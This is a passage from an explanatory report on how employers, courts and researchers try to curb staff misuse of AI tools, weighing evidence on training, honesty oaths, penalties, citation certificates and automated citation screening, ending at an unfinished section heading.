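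These controls can work even if neutralization theory is wrong. If the analyst sends the summary out of habit, without any excuse in mind, the report still can't go out until the figures are checked. This is an advantage because there is little evidence that office workers' excuses come before their violations. But a control can create a new excuse. Once a colleague checks a sample, the analyst may tell herself that someone else will catch the mistakes, as moral disengagement theory would predict.

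### Does the misconduct just move elsewhere?

Clarke's 1980 article acknowledges the common objection that physical measures merely suppress the impulse to offend, which then comes out on another occasion, perhaps in a more harmful form. On this view, situational prevention leaves the causes of crime untouched and the crime moves elsewhere. Criminologists call this displacement.

Conversely, offenders who don't know exactly what a new measure covers may stop offending in places or ways that it doesn't reach. Criminologists call this diffusion of benefits. If a company began filtering client names out of prompts, for example, staff might also become more careful with personnel files.

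Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers (2009) looked for displacement and diffusion in evaluations of situational measures. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, 102 of more than 200 evaluations allowed some check for these effects, and these gave 574 observations. Two people independently coded each observation, and Guerette and Bowers found displacement in 26% and diffusion in 27%. In a guide for police, the Center adds that displacement, where it occurs, tends to be smaller than the gains.

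This is good evidence that crime does not always move, but weaker evidence that it seldom does, because researchers can find displacement only where they look. About half the evaluations did not allow a check for displacement, and many of the observations came from the same projects. The coders also used a modest standard, recording whether the evidence was "consistent with" each effect. The Center recommends the numbers only as a general guide.

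Another reason not to apply the 26% to AI is that an employee can switch methods more easily than a burglar can switch targets. A burglar who finds a street well protected has to travel to another one and learn which houses are worth the trouble. If the company blocks the analyst's chatbot, she can photograph the screen with her phone within seconds, and the employer then loses whatever record its own network would have kept. The more harmful form that Clarke's critics feared is therefore quite plausible here.

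Displacement also depends on what the person wants. The analyst wants a finished summary and has no interest in breaking a rule for its own sake, so she has little reason to go elsewhere if the approved tool produces one in time. Blocking her chatbot without moving her deadline gives her a strong reason to look for another tool.

This partly answers the complaint about causes. Much AI misuse results from the setting itself, such as a poor tool or an unrealistic schedule, and assisting compliance or reducing frustration addresses that directly. But filters and templates can't fix causes outside the software, such as a firm promising its clients more reports than its staff have time to check.

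### Treating staff as suspects

Cornish and Clarke note that situational prevention is also criticized on civil liberties grounds, but they refer readers elsewhere for the debate. In an office, the concern is that a control aimed at a few offenders applies to everybody. Willison's table includes drug testing, and the script for the invoice fraud includes fingerprint checks. Such measures may be reasonable against someone stealing £15,000, but they would be excessive for employees who mostly want to finish their work. Padayachee's fake records go further because they bait staff, and Padayachee acknowledges that decoys raise legal and ethical concerns.

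Wortley distinguished hard controls, such as locks, screens and dictatorial notices, from softer ones that people barely notice. He argued that hard controls can provoke defiance or displacement, which is a practical reason for restraint in using them. Cornish and Clarke thought this distinction too neat, because controls that reduce opportunities can be unobtrusive and posted rules can be quite irritating. The distinction still helps in choosing between design changes for AI at work. A template that shows the source beside each figure and software that photographs the analyst's screen every minute both work even if the analyst ignores their message, but only the template also helps her do her job.

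### How strong is the evidence for offices?

Situational prevention has a good record against traditional crime, and NSCR says experiments have often supported it. The chapter *Situational Crime Prevention*, from a series on crime prevention and security management, describes it as by far the most common way of trying to prevent cybercrime, but says it is still unclear whether it works for that purpose.

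Ho, Ko and Mazerolle (2023), in *Situational Crime Prevention (SCP) techniques to prevent and control cybercrimes*, reviewed 352 articles from computer science, criminal justice and criminology. They found that most research applying the approach to cybercrime used only a few of the 25 techniques and rarely explained how a technique was supposed to reduce a particular opportunity. Much cybercrime also has little to do with employees. Someone who defrauds strangers online has different motives from the analyst and usually no manager, so an employer might learn little about AI misuse even from a well-tested control against online fraud.

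Organisations also often introduce several measures at once, which, as Cornish and Clarke note, makes it especially hard to work out why a technique succeeded. A firm would learn more by introducing an approved chatbot in some departments a few months before the rest and changing nothing else.

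## Do training, reminders and pledges change behaviour?

Telling staff to follow the rules is cheaper than rebuilding their software, so a design change is worth making only if it works better.

Urging people to behave well usually has little effect. In one large workplace trial, security training reduced mistakes by about two percentage points, and in another the trained staff did slightly worse. Promises to be honest worked better in an online game, especially when they named the specific action the person was about to take. Signing a form at the top instead of the bottom, a practice governments once adopted, makes no detectable difference. Training in the use of AI is harder to judge because the most relevant trial had no untrained group.

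### Arguing against the excuse

If excuses let people break rules they accept, an employer could try answering the excuses in advance. In a conventional message, the firm would warn the analyst that it punishes people who paste client data into their own chatbots. In a message aimed at her excuse, it would tell her that a five o'clock deadline doesn't make doing so acceptable, and that she should ask for another hour.

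A 2013 scenario study of password rules compared messages that argued against excuses with messages about penalties. It covered three of the excuses in Siponen and Vance's survey: denial of injury, the metaphor of the ledger and the defense of necessity. The study was a factorial survey, which systematically varies the details of short scenarios to see how each one affects people's answers. Messages that argued against excuses reduced intentions to break the policy about as well as messages about penalties. Positively and negatively worded messages worked equally well, although the researchers had expected negative wording to be more persuasive.

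This is better evidence than a correlation between excuses and intentions, because the researchers decided which message appeared in each scenario. But they still measured only what people said they would do. Answering excuses also worked only as well as threatening penalties, which is a modest result given that expected penalties had no detectable effect in Siponen and Vance's survey once the analysis included excuses. A security department could reasonably replace some of its warnings with answers to common excuses, since both take about the same effort to write, but the answers would have to be true. For example, employees who have just been given a half-hour deadline won't be persuaded that there is always time to check a summary.

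### Security training at UC San Diego Health

The best evidence on workplace training concerns phishing, in which a fake email tricks people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. Between January and October 2023, the medical centre UC San Diego Health sent its staff eight rounds of simulated phishing emails. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, analysed the results for 19,789 employees.

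The medical centre had randomly divided the employees into five groups. In four groups, anyone who clicked the link landed on a training page. The page gave either general advice or advice about the email they had just fallen for, and it was either plain text or an exercise with questions. Anyone in the fifth group who clicked saw only an error message.

On average, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the untrained group, a relative reduction of 9.5%. The subject of the email made far more difference, as these six examples from the ten emails show.

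| Subject of the fake email | Clicked, no training | Clicked, four training groups |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.5% to 2.4% |
| Login account | 3.4% | 1.0% to 1.3% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.3% to 9.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4% to 20.1% |
| Dress code | 30.0% | 26.9% to 27.4% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9% to 32.0% |

An employer that sent the vacation email in January and the login email in June would see far fewer clicks in June, and might well credit its training. Ho and colleagues suspect that something like this explains the better results of some earlier workplace studies, which had no untrained group for comparison. A firm could make the same mistake with AI if it counted unchecked errors in a busy March, ran a course, and counted again in a quiet July.

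Few employees took much notice of the training. Depending on the format, between 37% and 51% of training sessions ended the moment the page opened, and employees completed only 24% of sessions. They were about as likely to complete a repeat session as their first one, so boredom from repetition doesn't seem to be the reason. Laboratory studies have generally found larger benefits, and their volunteers spent much longer on the material (15 minutes in one study).

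Employees who had finished one of the interactive exercises were 19% less likely to click on later emails than those who had seen an exercise but not finished it. They may have been more careful to begin with. Ho and colleagues think the exercise itself probably helped, because employees who completed a plain page did no better than those who didn't. That argument is not very strong, because completing the plain page took only a click on a button at the bottom, while completing the exercise meant answering every question. Employees who completed the exercise were therefore more likely to be diligent than those who completed the plain page.

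The medical centre also required everyone to take a yearly security course that covered phishing at length. Employees who had completed it in the past month clicked about as often as those who had not taken it for over a year. Because the course was compulsory, Ho and colleagues had no untrained group for comparison and can't rule out that it gave everyone some lasting benefit. But if people learned from the course and gradually forgot it, as earlier studies of security quizzes suggest they do within months, those who had taken it recently should have clicked less often.

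Other randomised trials have been no more encouraging. Ho and colleagues describe a trial by Daniele Lain and others that sent eight simulated phishing emails to 14,000 employees of one company over 15 months. Those who received training clicked more often than those who did not. An earlier trial by Deanna Caputo and others found that training made no significant difference over three rounds of emails. In a later, smaller study by Lain's team, training reduced clicks a little, but no more than emails that only warned people of the consequences of failing again. Ho and colleagues infer that the useful part of training may be the reminder that phishing exists, in which case a short email would do almost as much good as a course.

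These trials measured what people did at work, so they are much stronger evidence than surveys of intention. But they are better evidence about whether training will make people check AI output than about whether it will stop them using forbidden tools. Someone who clicks a phishing link has been fooled, much like someone who reads a fluent AI summary and fails to notice a wrong figure. The analyst, by contrast, knew that she was pasting client data into an unapproved tool. The reason to doubt training in her case is different, because she already knows the rule and a course that teaches it would add nothing.

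### Signing at the top of the form

A reminder could also fail by arriving too late. People usually sign a form at the end, after they have decided whether to lie. In 2012, Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar, Francesca Gino, Dan Ariely and Max Bazerman reported that people were more honest when they signed a declaration of truthfulness at the top. The signature was supposed to bring ethics to mind before they had a chance to cheat.

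Their paper contained two laboratory experiments, with 101 and 60 participants, and one field experiment. In the laboratory, people did a task for money and then reported their earnings and travel expenses on a tax form. In the field experiment, 13,488 customers of a car insurer reported their odometer readings on a form. Drivers have a reason to understate how far they drive. Those who signed at the top of the form reported driving 10.3% more than those who signed at the bottom. Governments around the world tried to apply the finding.

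Kristal, Whillans and colleagues (2020), in *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*, reported six new studies with a total of 5,794 participants. All five original researchers joined the project for the last study, which repeated their first laboratory experiment with 1,235 people. In the original, signing first had reduced the performance people claimed by about one standard deviation. In the repeat, the difference was 0.04 standard deviations, indistinguishable from zero. The other five studies used die rolls and word puzzles, both online and in person, and also found no effect. Kristal and colleagues also cite a UK local authority's experiment that moved the signature on a real form and found no significant difference.

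After the replication failed, the team re-examined the insurance data and found that the two groups' odometer readings had differed by about 15,000 miles before the experiment began, although customers were supposed to have been assigned at random. Kristal and colleagues suggested that the randomisation might have failed.

In 2021, Data Colada, a blog where behavioural scientists examine published research, and a group of anonymous researchers showed that the data were fabricated. In a genuine sample, most people drive a moderate distance and a few drive a great deal. In these data, as many people had driven 40,000 miles as 10,000 or 1,000, and nobody had driven more than 50,000, as one would expect from a random number generator. Thousands of customers had also supposedly written their mileage by hand, yet the figures showed no tendency towards rounding. Nobody could tell from the data who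 had fabricated them. The journal retracted the paper, as Retraction Watch's *Highly criticized paper on dishonesty retracted* describes.

The failed replication tested the position of the signature. Kristal and colleagues do not claim that declarations of honesty are useless, although their two comparisons between signing at the bottom and not signing at all also showed no difference. An employer has no reason to move "I have checked this output" from the end of a report template to the beginning, but it might still want the signature as a record.

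### Why the wording of a promise matters

The content of an honesty pledge seems to matter more than where people sign it. In *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good*, Zickfeld, Scigala and colleagues tested 21 honesty oaths on 21,506 people in the UK and US. Participants earned money from an online task and then reported their income, on which they owed tax. They could under-report it without risk of punishment. One group took no oath.

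Ten of the oaths improved tax compliance by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the other eleven had no detectable effect. *Do honesty oaths really make us behave honestly?* (Young, 2025) gives examples of both kinds, and the table adds hypothetical equivalents for the analyst's report.

| What the oath emphasised | Wording or content in the tax game | Did it help? | Possible version for an AI summary |
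|---|---|---|---|
| The exact act | A promise of honesty when reporting income from this task | Yes, the most of any | "I will compare each figure in this summary with the client's file." |
| No middle ground | "Either the reporting is honest or it is not" | Yes | "Either I opened the source or I didn't." |
| A specific cost to others | Less money would go to the Red Cross | Yes | "The client will set its prices from these figures." |
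| The person's character | "I am an honest person" | Not detectably | "I am a responsible user of AI." |
| A general social good | "Honesty fosters trust in society" | Not detectably | "Careful use of AI builds trust." |

People who took the most effective oath left 11.6% of the tax they owed unpaid, compared with 21% for people who took no oath. This 9.4-point difference is slightly larger than the maximum of 8.5 points in the researchers' summary, presumably because the two figures were calculated differently.

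The researchers think the specific statements worked because they made it harder for people to justify lying to themselves. Neutralization theory would predict much the same. Someone who excuses a lie already thinks of herself as honest, so affirming her honesty doesn't stop her from deciding that this particular lie doesn't count. It is harder to find an exception to a promise about the number she is about to type. The die-rolling experiments by Köbis and colleagues are consistent with this, since people cheated more when they could give a machine a vague goal than when they had to spell out the lie. Still, the results of the oath study show only which wordings worked, and the researchers' explanation of why is an interpretation.

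The difference between the oaths that worked and those that failed is also less clear than the table suggests. With 22 groups, each oath was tested on only about 980 people, so the study could easily have missed a benefit of two or three points, and some of the eleven oaths that seemed to fail may help slightly. The 44 experts who proposed and selected the oaths could not predict which would do best, so an employer's guess about its own wording also deserves little confidence.

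Other details made less difference. Taking the oath just before reporting income worked slightly better than taking it before the task began. Typing out the words worked better than ticking a box for the most effective oath and for one about responsibility, but not for the oaths in general. Typing may have helped because people had to read what they were agreeing to.

Smaller studies had similar results, with some caveats. In *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?*, future managers played a game in which they could send another player a true or a false message. A truth-telling oath reduced the share of dishonest messages from 56% to 41%, though the overall drop could be due to chance (one-sided p = 0.07). The oath more than halved selfish lies but reduced lies that benefited both players much less. This suggests that an oath may work less well for AI use at work, where an employee who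 sends an unchecked summary on time can tell herself that the client benefits too.

*Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* reports studies in which oaths reduced dishonesty slightly on average, by about 0.13 of a standard deviation. In one study, the oath made people less honest, which the researchers attributed to resentment at being asked to take it. They also note that earlier research had found little evidence that oaths work outside the laboratory.

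The tax game also took place in a single online session. An office worker who uses AI 200 times a year would type the same promise 200 times, and within a few months she might do it without thinking. IESE's *Honesty oaths can help companies curb dishonest behavior* (2025) calls honesty oaths a mainstay of business and mentions the MBA oath and the Dutch banker's oath. Such professional oaths cover a whole career in general terms, so they have little of the precision that helped in the tax game.

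### Training people to question AI

Trials of AI training are the most relevant evidence here, but few of them test whether trained people check AI output more than untrained people do.

The closest study is *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025), a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional reference sources. A randomly chosen half of the doctors received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of the doctors consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research.

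Independent doctors, who didn't know which group each answer came from, scored the quality of the reasoning. Participants who had received sound advice averaged 84.9%, and those who had received flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the planted errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the gap on those cases must have been about twice as large.

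Qazi and colleagues conclude that even AI-trained doctors are vulnerable to automation bias. They are probably right, but the trial exaggerates the problem somewhat because one group had good advice on six cases and the other on only three. A doctor who spotted every planted error and worked those cases out alone would still tend to score lower than a colleague who had the correct answers on the screen. A third group with no AI would have shown how much of the gap came from bad advice and how much from the lack of good advice.

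The trial also can't show whether the course helped. Untrained doctors might also have lost 14 points, or they might have lost 30. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign doctors to take the course or not, then give both groups the flawed recommendations. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI (2026)* describes a pilot in which second-year medical students attended a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then did diagnostic exercises with a chatbot. It notes that evidence on automation bias this early in medical training is still limited.

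A follow-up trial suggests that help at the moment of decision can improve on training alone. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 AI-trained doctors all faced planted errors, and those who also saw accuracy ratings on the screen scored 7.6 points higher. Their training took twenty hours, already more than most employers would give an analyst.

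AI training may still help people who don't yet know the risks or the rules. Participants in the phishing trials already knew that phishing exists, so the trials are a poor guide to what happens when people learn something new. But a paragraph is enough to tell staff which tools are approved, and repeating it in an hour-long course every year would probably add very little.

### Where exhortation is worth using

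For staff who already know the rule, the most promising of these measures is a specific pledge made at the point where they could break it. If the analyst had to type "I have compared these figures with the client's file" before sending her report, she could not knowingly skip the comparison without lying. Some people would still lie. In the tax game, more than a tenth of the tax went unpaid even under the most effective oath, and the players faced no deadline pressure like hers. The pledge is also unlikely to help if she sincerely believes she has checked the figures because the summary looked right.

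A promise about data could work the same way. "This text contains no client information" is better than "I will use AI responsibly", but an employer can require it only in the approved tool, so employees who have already switched to personal chatbots won't be asked to make it.

Short, cheap reminders are worth sending, since longer training did no better than a warning email in the one comparison available. An employer that wants to keep its annual AI course could make it interactive, though the evidence that this helps is weak. It should not treat course completions as evidence of fewer violations.

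These results give a rough standard for judging design changes. A control on AI use that reduces violations by a tenth does no better than the phishing training at UC San Diego Health. One that halves them matches the best honesty oath, and the result would be more impressive because it came from a real office. Employers could test both approaches themselves by asking some teams to make a specific promise, giving others a built-in check and giving the rest neither. For several months, someone would compare a random sample of each team's figures with their sources.

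## What do the courts show about penalties, certificates and built-in checks?

Courts have tried promises and penalties on a larger scale than any employer. Lawyers vouch for every filing they sign, and judges can fine them for citing cases that don't exist. A lawyer who looked for such a case would not find it, so these false citations are evidence of skipped verification, and they are its best-documented form.

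The evidence from courts does not show whether penalties make lawyers check their filings more often. Certificates mostly repeat a duty that lawyers already have. A requirement to attach the cited cases, or automatic screening of filings, would be harder to ignore, but courts have hardly tried either for this purpose, and screening software still misses some serious errors.

### How many cases there are

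Damien Charlotin, a French legal researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions about material invented by AI. It held 2,334 cases in late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). With a few exceptions, Charlotin includes a decision only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on such material, so the database misses false citations that nobody noticed. Many of its entries record a warning rather than a penalty.

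Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analysed a copy of the database from 12 October 2026 and found that 885 of the 1,492 US entries involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. People representing themselves usually have no legal training and are not working for an employer, so their entries are weak evidence of how staff behave. The lawyer entries are more relevant. They rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

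The total number of cases is still growing, but more slowly. Across all countries and types of party, Charlotin logged 462 new cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Robert gives 117 for the fourth quarter with more than five weeks left, a pace that would bring it to about 200. These numbers may still rise as Charlotin learns of more decisions. He attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools, and told Robert that there are not that many cases, all things considered.

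### Fines, disclosure rules and signatures

In *Mata v. Avianca*, the first famous case, a New York federal court imposed a $5,000 penalty in June 2023. The largest amounts are now much higher, and Vaquill's top figure for a US case involving a lawyer is $110,204, in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York federal judge imposed sanctions that ended a case, then in October 2026 ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his use of AI.

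Most lawyers in the database paid far less, or nothing. Vaquill found a dollar amount for only 158 of the 587 lawyer entries. The median amount, which includes opponents' legal fees as well as fines, was $3,000. That is below the *Mata* penalty, so a few huge awards don't show that the typical penalty has risen. Judges also disagree about what the conduct deserves. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes an appeal in which the majority only reminded a lawyer to take care, while a dissenting judge wanted sanctions like those the court had imposed in other recent cases.

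Some courts base the penalty partly on what the lawyer does after someone spots the error. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have imposed less if she had been more forthcoming. This gives lawyers a good reason to admit errors, but it also means that a lawyer deciding whether to look up one more case can expect a prompt apology to reduce the penalty.

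Individual judges have also issued standing orders, which set rules for every case before them. Ropes & Gray, a law firm that tracks such orders, describes one by a Judge Broderick that requires a certificate from people who use generative AI to prepare a filing, but not from those who use it for research. The exemption is strange because chatbots are most likely to invent cases when used for research.

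New York and Florida moved away from requiring disclosure of AI use in court in 2026. The New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) added Part 161 to the state's court rules from 1 June. It says that lawyers and parties should not have to disclose their use of AI, since their duties are the same whether or not they used it. Individual courts may adopt a model rule under which anyone who signs a paper certifies that they have carefully reviewed it and that it contains no fabricated material.

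The Florida Supreme Court's *Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (2026), issued on 28 May, requires anyone who signs a filing to represent that its legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited", and expressly allows sanctions for violations. The rule also covers filings written without AI. The court replaced the differing AI certificates and disclosures that Florida's circuit courts had required, according to Jones Day's *Supreme Court of Florida Creates Statewide Standard for Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2026).

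### Why the counts don't show whether penalties work

The jump in US lawyer cases from 14 to 207 in a year does not show that fines fail to deter lawyers, because more lawyers were using AI and more people were looking for its mistakes. For example, if AI helped write five times as many filings in the second year, and judges were three times as likely to notice a false citation and write about it, the count would rise fifteenfold, close to the actual increase, even if lawyers were exactly as careful as before.

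Evidence suggests that both AI use and its detection have grown, but neither has been measured well. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports that hardly any complaints filed in Santa Clara, California, looked AI-assisted in 2022, but over a third of those examined from 2026 did. The researchers calibrated their method carefully, but they found that one detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same complaints depending on its settings. Charlotin began his database only in April 2025, and he now has software that checks citations. In one Kansas case, the software found at least two invented citations in a brief after the court had left open whether there were any.

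The more recent decline is equally poor evidence that fines work. If chatbots invent fewer cases, lawyers who never check will be caught less often. Lawyers may even be checking less than in 2024, because they have got used to tools that are nearly always right.

The counts have no comparison group of similar lawyers who faced no penalty or a different rule. Florida's circuits had different rules until 2026, so researchers could still compare old filings from circuits that required certificates with filings from those that did not. New York's optional model rule will create similar differences, although the courts with the most trouble may adopt it first. For a fair comparison, researchers would need to look up every citation in a random sample of filings, because the number of errors that judges mention depends on how closely judges check as well as how careful lawyers are.

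### Do small firms' circumstances matter?

Most of the 114 US lawyer cases that Pfefferkorn analysed involved solo or small firms, though that alone doesn't show that their lawyers are more careless. Plaintiffs' lawyers submitted more of the faulty filings (56%) than defence lawyers did (31%), which may reflect the kind of work small firms do.

Pfefferkorn thinks small firms' circumstances contribute to the mistakes. Their lawyers struggle with busy caseloads, unreliable support, and illness or caring duties at home. These problems predate AI, which was supposed to save them time but also gave them a new way to make mistakes. Two of the firms in the sample, however, had more than 1,000 lawyers.

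The price of legal databases probably explains less. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) note in *Who Checks the Citations?* that commercial providers can charge up to $100 per query, but CourtListener, a free database, contained about 90% of the cases cited in the federal appeal briefs they collected. A solo lawyer could therefore confirm for free that most of the cases in a brief exist. The search still takes time, which several lawyers told judges they did not have.

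Five lawyers appeared in more than one of Pfefferkorn's cases, including one whom courts called out four times in 30 days. That lawyer may have filed all four documents before the first judge objected, so the filing dates matter more than the ruling dates for judging whether getting caught changes behavior.

A rule that banned only ChatGPT would also miss many of these errors. Vaquill found that of the 117 US lawyer entries that name a tool, about 57 mention ChatGPT or a GPT model and 30 to 40 mention a product sold to lawyers.

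### When a judge's own staff skip the review

Courts have had similar trouble with their own employees. Staff of two US federal judges used AI on draft orders that were issued without the usual review. Senator Chuck Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, questioned two judges, according to The Law Reporters' *New York State Courts Issue AI Use Policy for Judges and Staff*.

These employees resemble the consulting firm's analyst more than a solo lawyer does, because they had a boss, colleagues and an established review. But an order could go out even if nobody had reviewed it. A filing system that held each order until a second person had opened the cited cases would have stopped both drafts, at least long enough for someone to look. A stricter AI policy would still have let unreviewed orders go out.

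### What a certificate adds

A certificate works by persuasion and by the threat of a penalty. In the tax game, honesty oaths worked best when people made promises about the exact act. Florida's wording is good by that standard, because a signer can check whether a case exists, whereas "I have used AI responsibly" could mean almost anything. Signers may also learn of a duty they didn't know they had. This matters most for people representing themselves, whom the rule also covers (LawNext, *Florida Supreme Court Tackles AI Hallucinations With New Rule*, 2026).

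The main objection to requiring AI certificates from lawyers is that their signature already carries the same promise. *Is This AI Rule Necessary?*, published by the New York State Bar Association, makes this argument against a proposed state law on AI in filings. A New York lawyer who signs a paper certifies that it has a proper basis after a reasonable inquiry. Lawyers who filed invented cases had generally signed under a similar duty, and a more explicit sentence won't stop someone who signs without reading. Pfefferkorn suggests it might help if every court made lawyers declare that they understand AI can be wrong, but expects some to sign and file invented cases anyway.

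Certificates that apply only to AI users have a further problem, because "use" is hard to define. The NYSBA article quotes Carolyn Elefant's public comment on a certification rule that the Fifth Circuit was considering in 2024 and decided not to adopt. She asked whether a lawyer "uses" generative AI by considering a suggested phrase and rejecting it. The Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, has used certificates more narrowly. In *Lnu v. Blanche* (June 2026), it fined lawyers $2,500 each, suspended them from practising before it for six months and required certificates from their firm for two years. Certificates may be more effective in that situation because the firm knows that the judges will be paying attention.

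### Attaching or linking to the cited cases

Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) reports Shay Elbaum's proposal to make lawyers and self-represented people attach a copy of every unpublished case (one that courts leave out of the official law reports) they cite. Like the Texas lawyer's demand for printouts, this passes the design-change test, because a lawyer normally has to find a case before attaching it. The judge and the other side also get the text without searching for it.

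The rule would require a lot of paperwork if it covered every case. The longest brief that Liu and colleagues collected had more than 1,000 citations. Limiting the rule to unpublished cases keeps the paperwork manageable, but an invented citation to a published case would still get through. Lawyers can also attach a real case that doesn't support their argument, or a fake one. In *Mata*, the court ordered the lawyers to produce the opinions they had cited, and they filed texts that ChatGPT had written. But producing a fake opinion is much riskier than leaving a citation unchecked, and harder to excuse as an oversight.

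Federal appeals courts already require parties to file a copy of any unpublished federal opinion they cite that is not in a public database. The rule predates chatbots and exists so that everyone can read the opinion. Its use shows that such a requirement is workable, but not whether it reduces false citations.

Mandatory hyperlinks would take less work. Each citation would link to the case, so anyone could check it with a click. An invented case has no genuine page to link to, and if its citation linked to a different case, the reader would see the mismatch. But software can insert links automatically, so a working link proves that the case exists but not that the lawyer read it. Many opinions are also behind paywalls, so a self-represented opponent can't open them.

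Some courts already ask for links in electronic filings for the reader's convenience, but nobody seems to have measured how the links affect false citations. Canada would be a good place to test this because its free database, CanLII, covers courts in every province. Liu and colleagues quote an Ontario tribunal's remark that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII".

### How often would a filing need correcting?

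The value of automatic screening depends on how often AI invents cases. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 drafting requests to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT, then looked up more than 8,000 citations. They counted a citation as false if the case did not exist or had a different name from the one given. About 25% of citations were false for the early GPT-3.5 models, 1.23% for the best version of GPT-4o from 2024, and 6.57% for GPT-5.1 from late 2025.

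Because a filing contains many citations, even a low rate of false citations can affect a large share of filings. If each citation has a 6.57% chance of being false, independently of the others, about 74% of filings with 20 citations would contain at least one false citation (1 − 0.9343^20). At the 1.23% rate, about 22% would.

The 74% figure is probably too high because it assumes that whether one citation is false is independent of whether the others are. A chatbot is more likely to invent cases on an obscure point of law, so false citations should cluster in certain filings. If the citations in each filing were either all real or all false, only 6.57% of filings would contain false ones. The true share is somewhere between the two figures.

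The 6.57% figure is also out of date for the best models. *NitiBench+* (2026), a November test on Thai law, found that the best models almost never cited a section that did not exist, even when working from memory. Weaker models still did so often, and GLM 5.3 Flash did so 14.9% of the time. Thai statutes are different from American case law, but the gap between models suggests that a lawyer's risk depends heavily on which one she uses. If one citation in a thousand were false, a filing with 20 citations would have about a 2% chance of containing a false one. Screening would then find far fewer errors, but lawyers would also have less reason to expect errors and look for them.

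### Can software catch the errors?

To test automatic checking, Liu and colleagues built a set of 1,300 short passages. They took 1,000 from federal appeal briefs filed before chatbots were common and planted errors in half of them. The other 300 were AI-written summaries of what a court had decided in a case, and most were wrong. The researchers tested several AI systems on 390 of the passages. The table shows the share of errors that GPT-5 and Claude Code found. GPT-5 worked step by step with legal databases and web search. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran the Opus 4.8 model with similar tools.

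| Type of error | Found by GPT-5 | Found by Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | 100% | 93.5% |
| The citation belongs to a case with another name | 100% | 83.8% |
| The quotation is not exact | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| The case does not support the claim | 83.2% | 66.4% |
| The page number is wrong | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| All errors | 84.4% | 62.8% |

Without the search tools, GPT-5 found only 58.2% of the errors. Wrong page numbers were hard to catch partly because free databases often leave out the official ones. The systems also found more than ten mistakes that lawyers had made in the original briefs, such as a misspelled case name.

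The perfect score for non-existent cases probably slightly overstates how well the system would do in practice. The researchers made up the series of law reports in those citations, while a chatbot can attach an invented case to a real series, which looks more plausible. The passages were also short, with a median of two citations each, yet GPT-5 reached its 30-step limit in 29.5% of the tests, so a full brief would need much more computing.

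False alarms are a bigger obstacle. Only 40.8% of the passages that GPT-5 flagged were wrong, compared with 76.1% for Claude Code. In ordinary filings, where errors are rarer than in the test, a larger share of the flags would be false. Some false alarms occur because a checker may treat a real case as invented when CourtListener, the free database, lacks it. GPT-5 did this with 25% of the real citations missing from CourtListener. The database lacked about 10% of the citations in the original briefs, so a flawless filing with 20 citations would have about two missing cases. At these rates, GPT-5 would raise about one false alarm for every two such filings from this cause alone.

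A court that automatically rejected flagged filings would therefore turn away many honest people, some of them on the day of a deadline. It would do better to show filers the flagged citations before submission and ask for a correction or a copy of the case. If a filer ignored the request, the court could send the flag to the judge and the other side.

*Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, proposes screening citations at or before filing, but doesn't report any court that does this. Its nearest example is a project by Stanford and Los Angeles County that introduced AI tools to check for defects in default judgments, which a court grants when one side doesn't respond. The project shows that a court is willing to screen documents with AI, but provides no evidence about false citations.

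Screening could also change which errors remain. The Fifth Circuit observed in February 2026 that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or statements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). A lawyer who knows that the court's software will catch invented cases may stop opening the cases she cites. She would then miss any real case that doesn't support her argument, an error that GPT-5 failed to catch about one time in six.

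## Does providing an approved AI tool work better than banning or blocking?

Supplying a better AI tool probably does more to stop staff from using personal chatbots than a written ban or a network block alone, because most people who use unapproved AI say they need it to get their work done. The evidence for this is fairly weak. It comes mainly from a security company's network data, vendors' case studies and interviews with managers, and none of it compares staff who received a tool with similar staff whose employer blocked personal chatbots.

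An approved tool takes away the excuse that there was no other way to finish on time, and it may make following the rule quicker than breaking it. But the consulting analyst can still open her personal account in another tab, and she may prefer it.

Blocking a site makes the rule harder to break. It also removes a different excuse, because someone who has just read that the company doesn't allow a site can't claim to have thought it was allowed. But the analyst still has her deadline, so the main risk is that she switches to her phone or to a chatbot that isn't on the block list yet. A written ban with no software to enforce it is weaker still, because breaking it takes no extra effort. Of the eight blind and low-vision software professionals whose companies prohibited generative AI, five used it anyway.

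### Personal and company accounts

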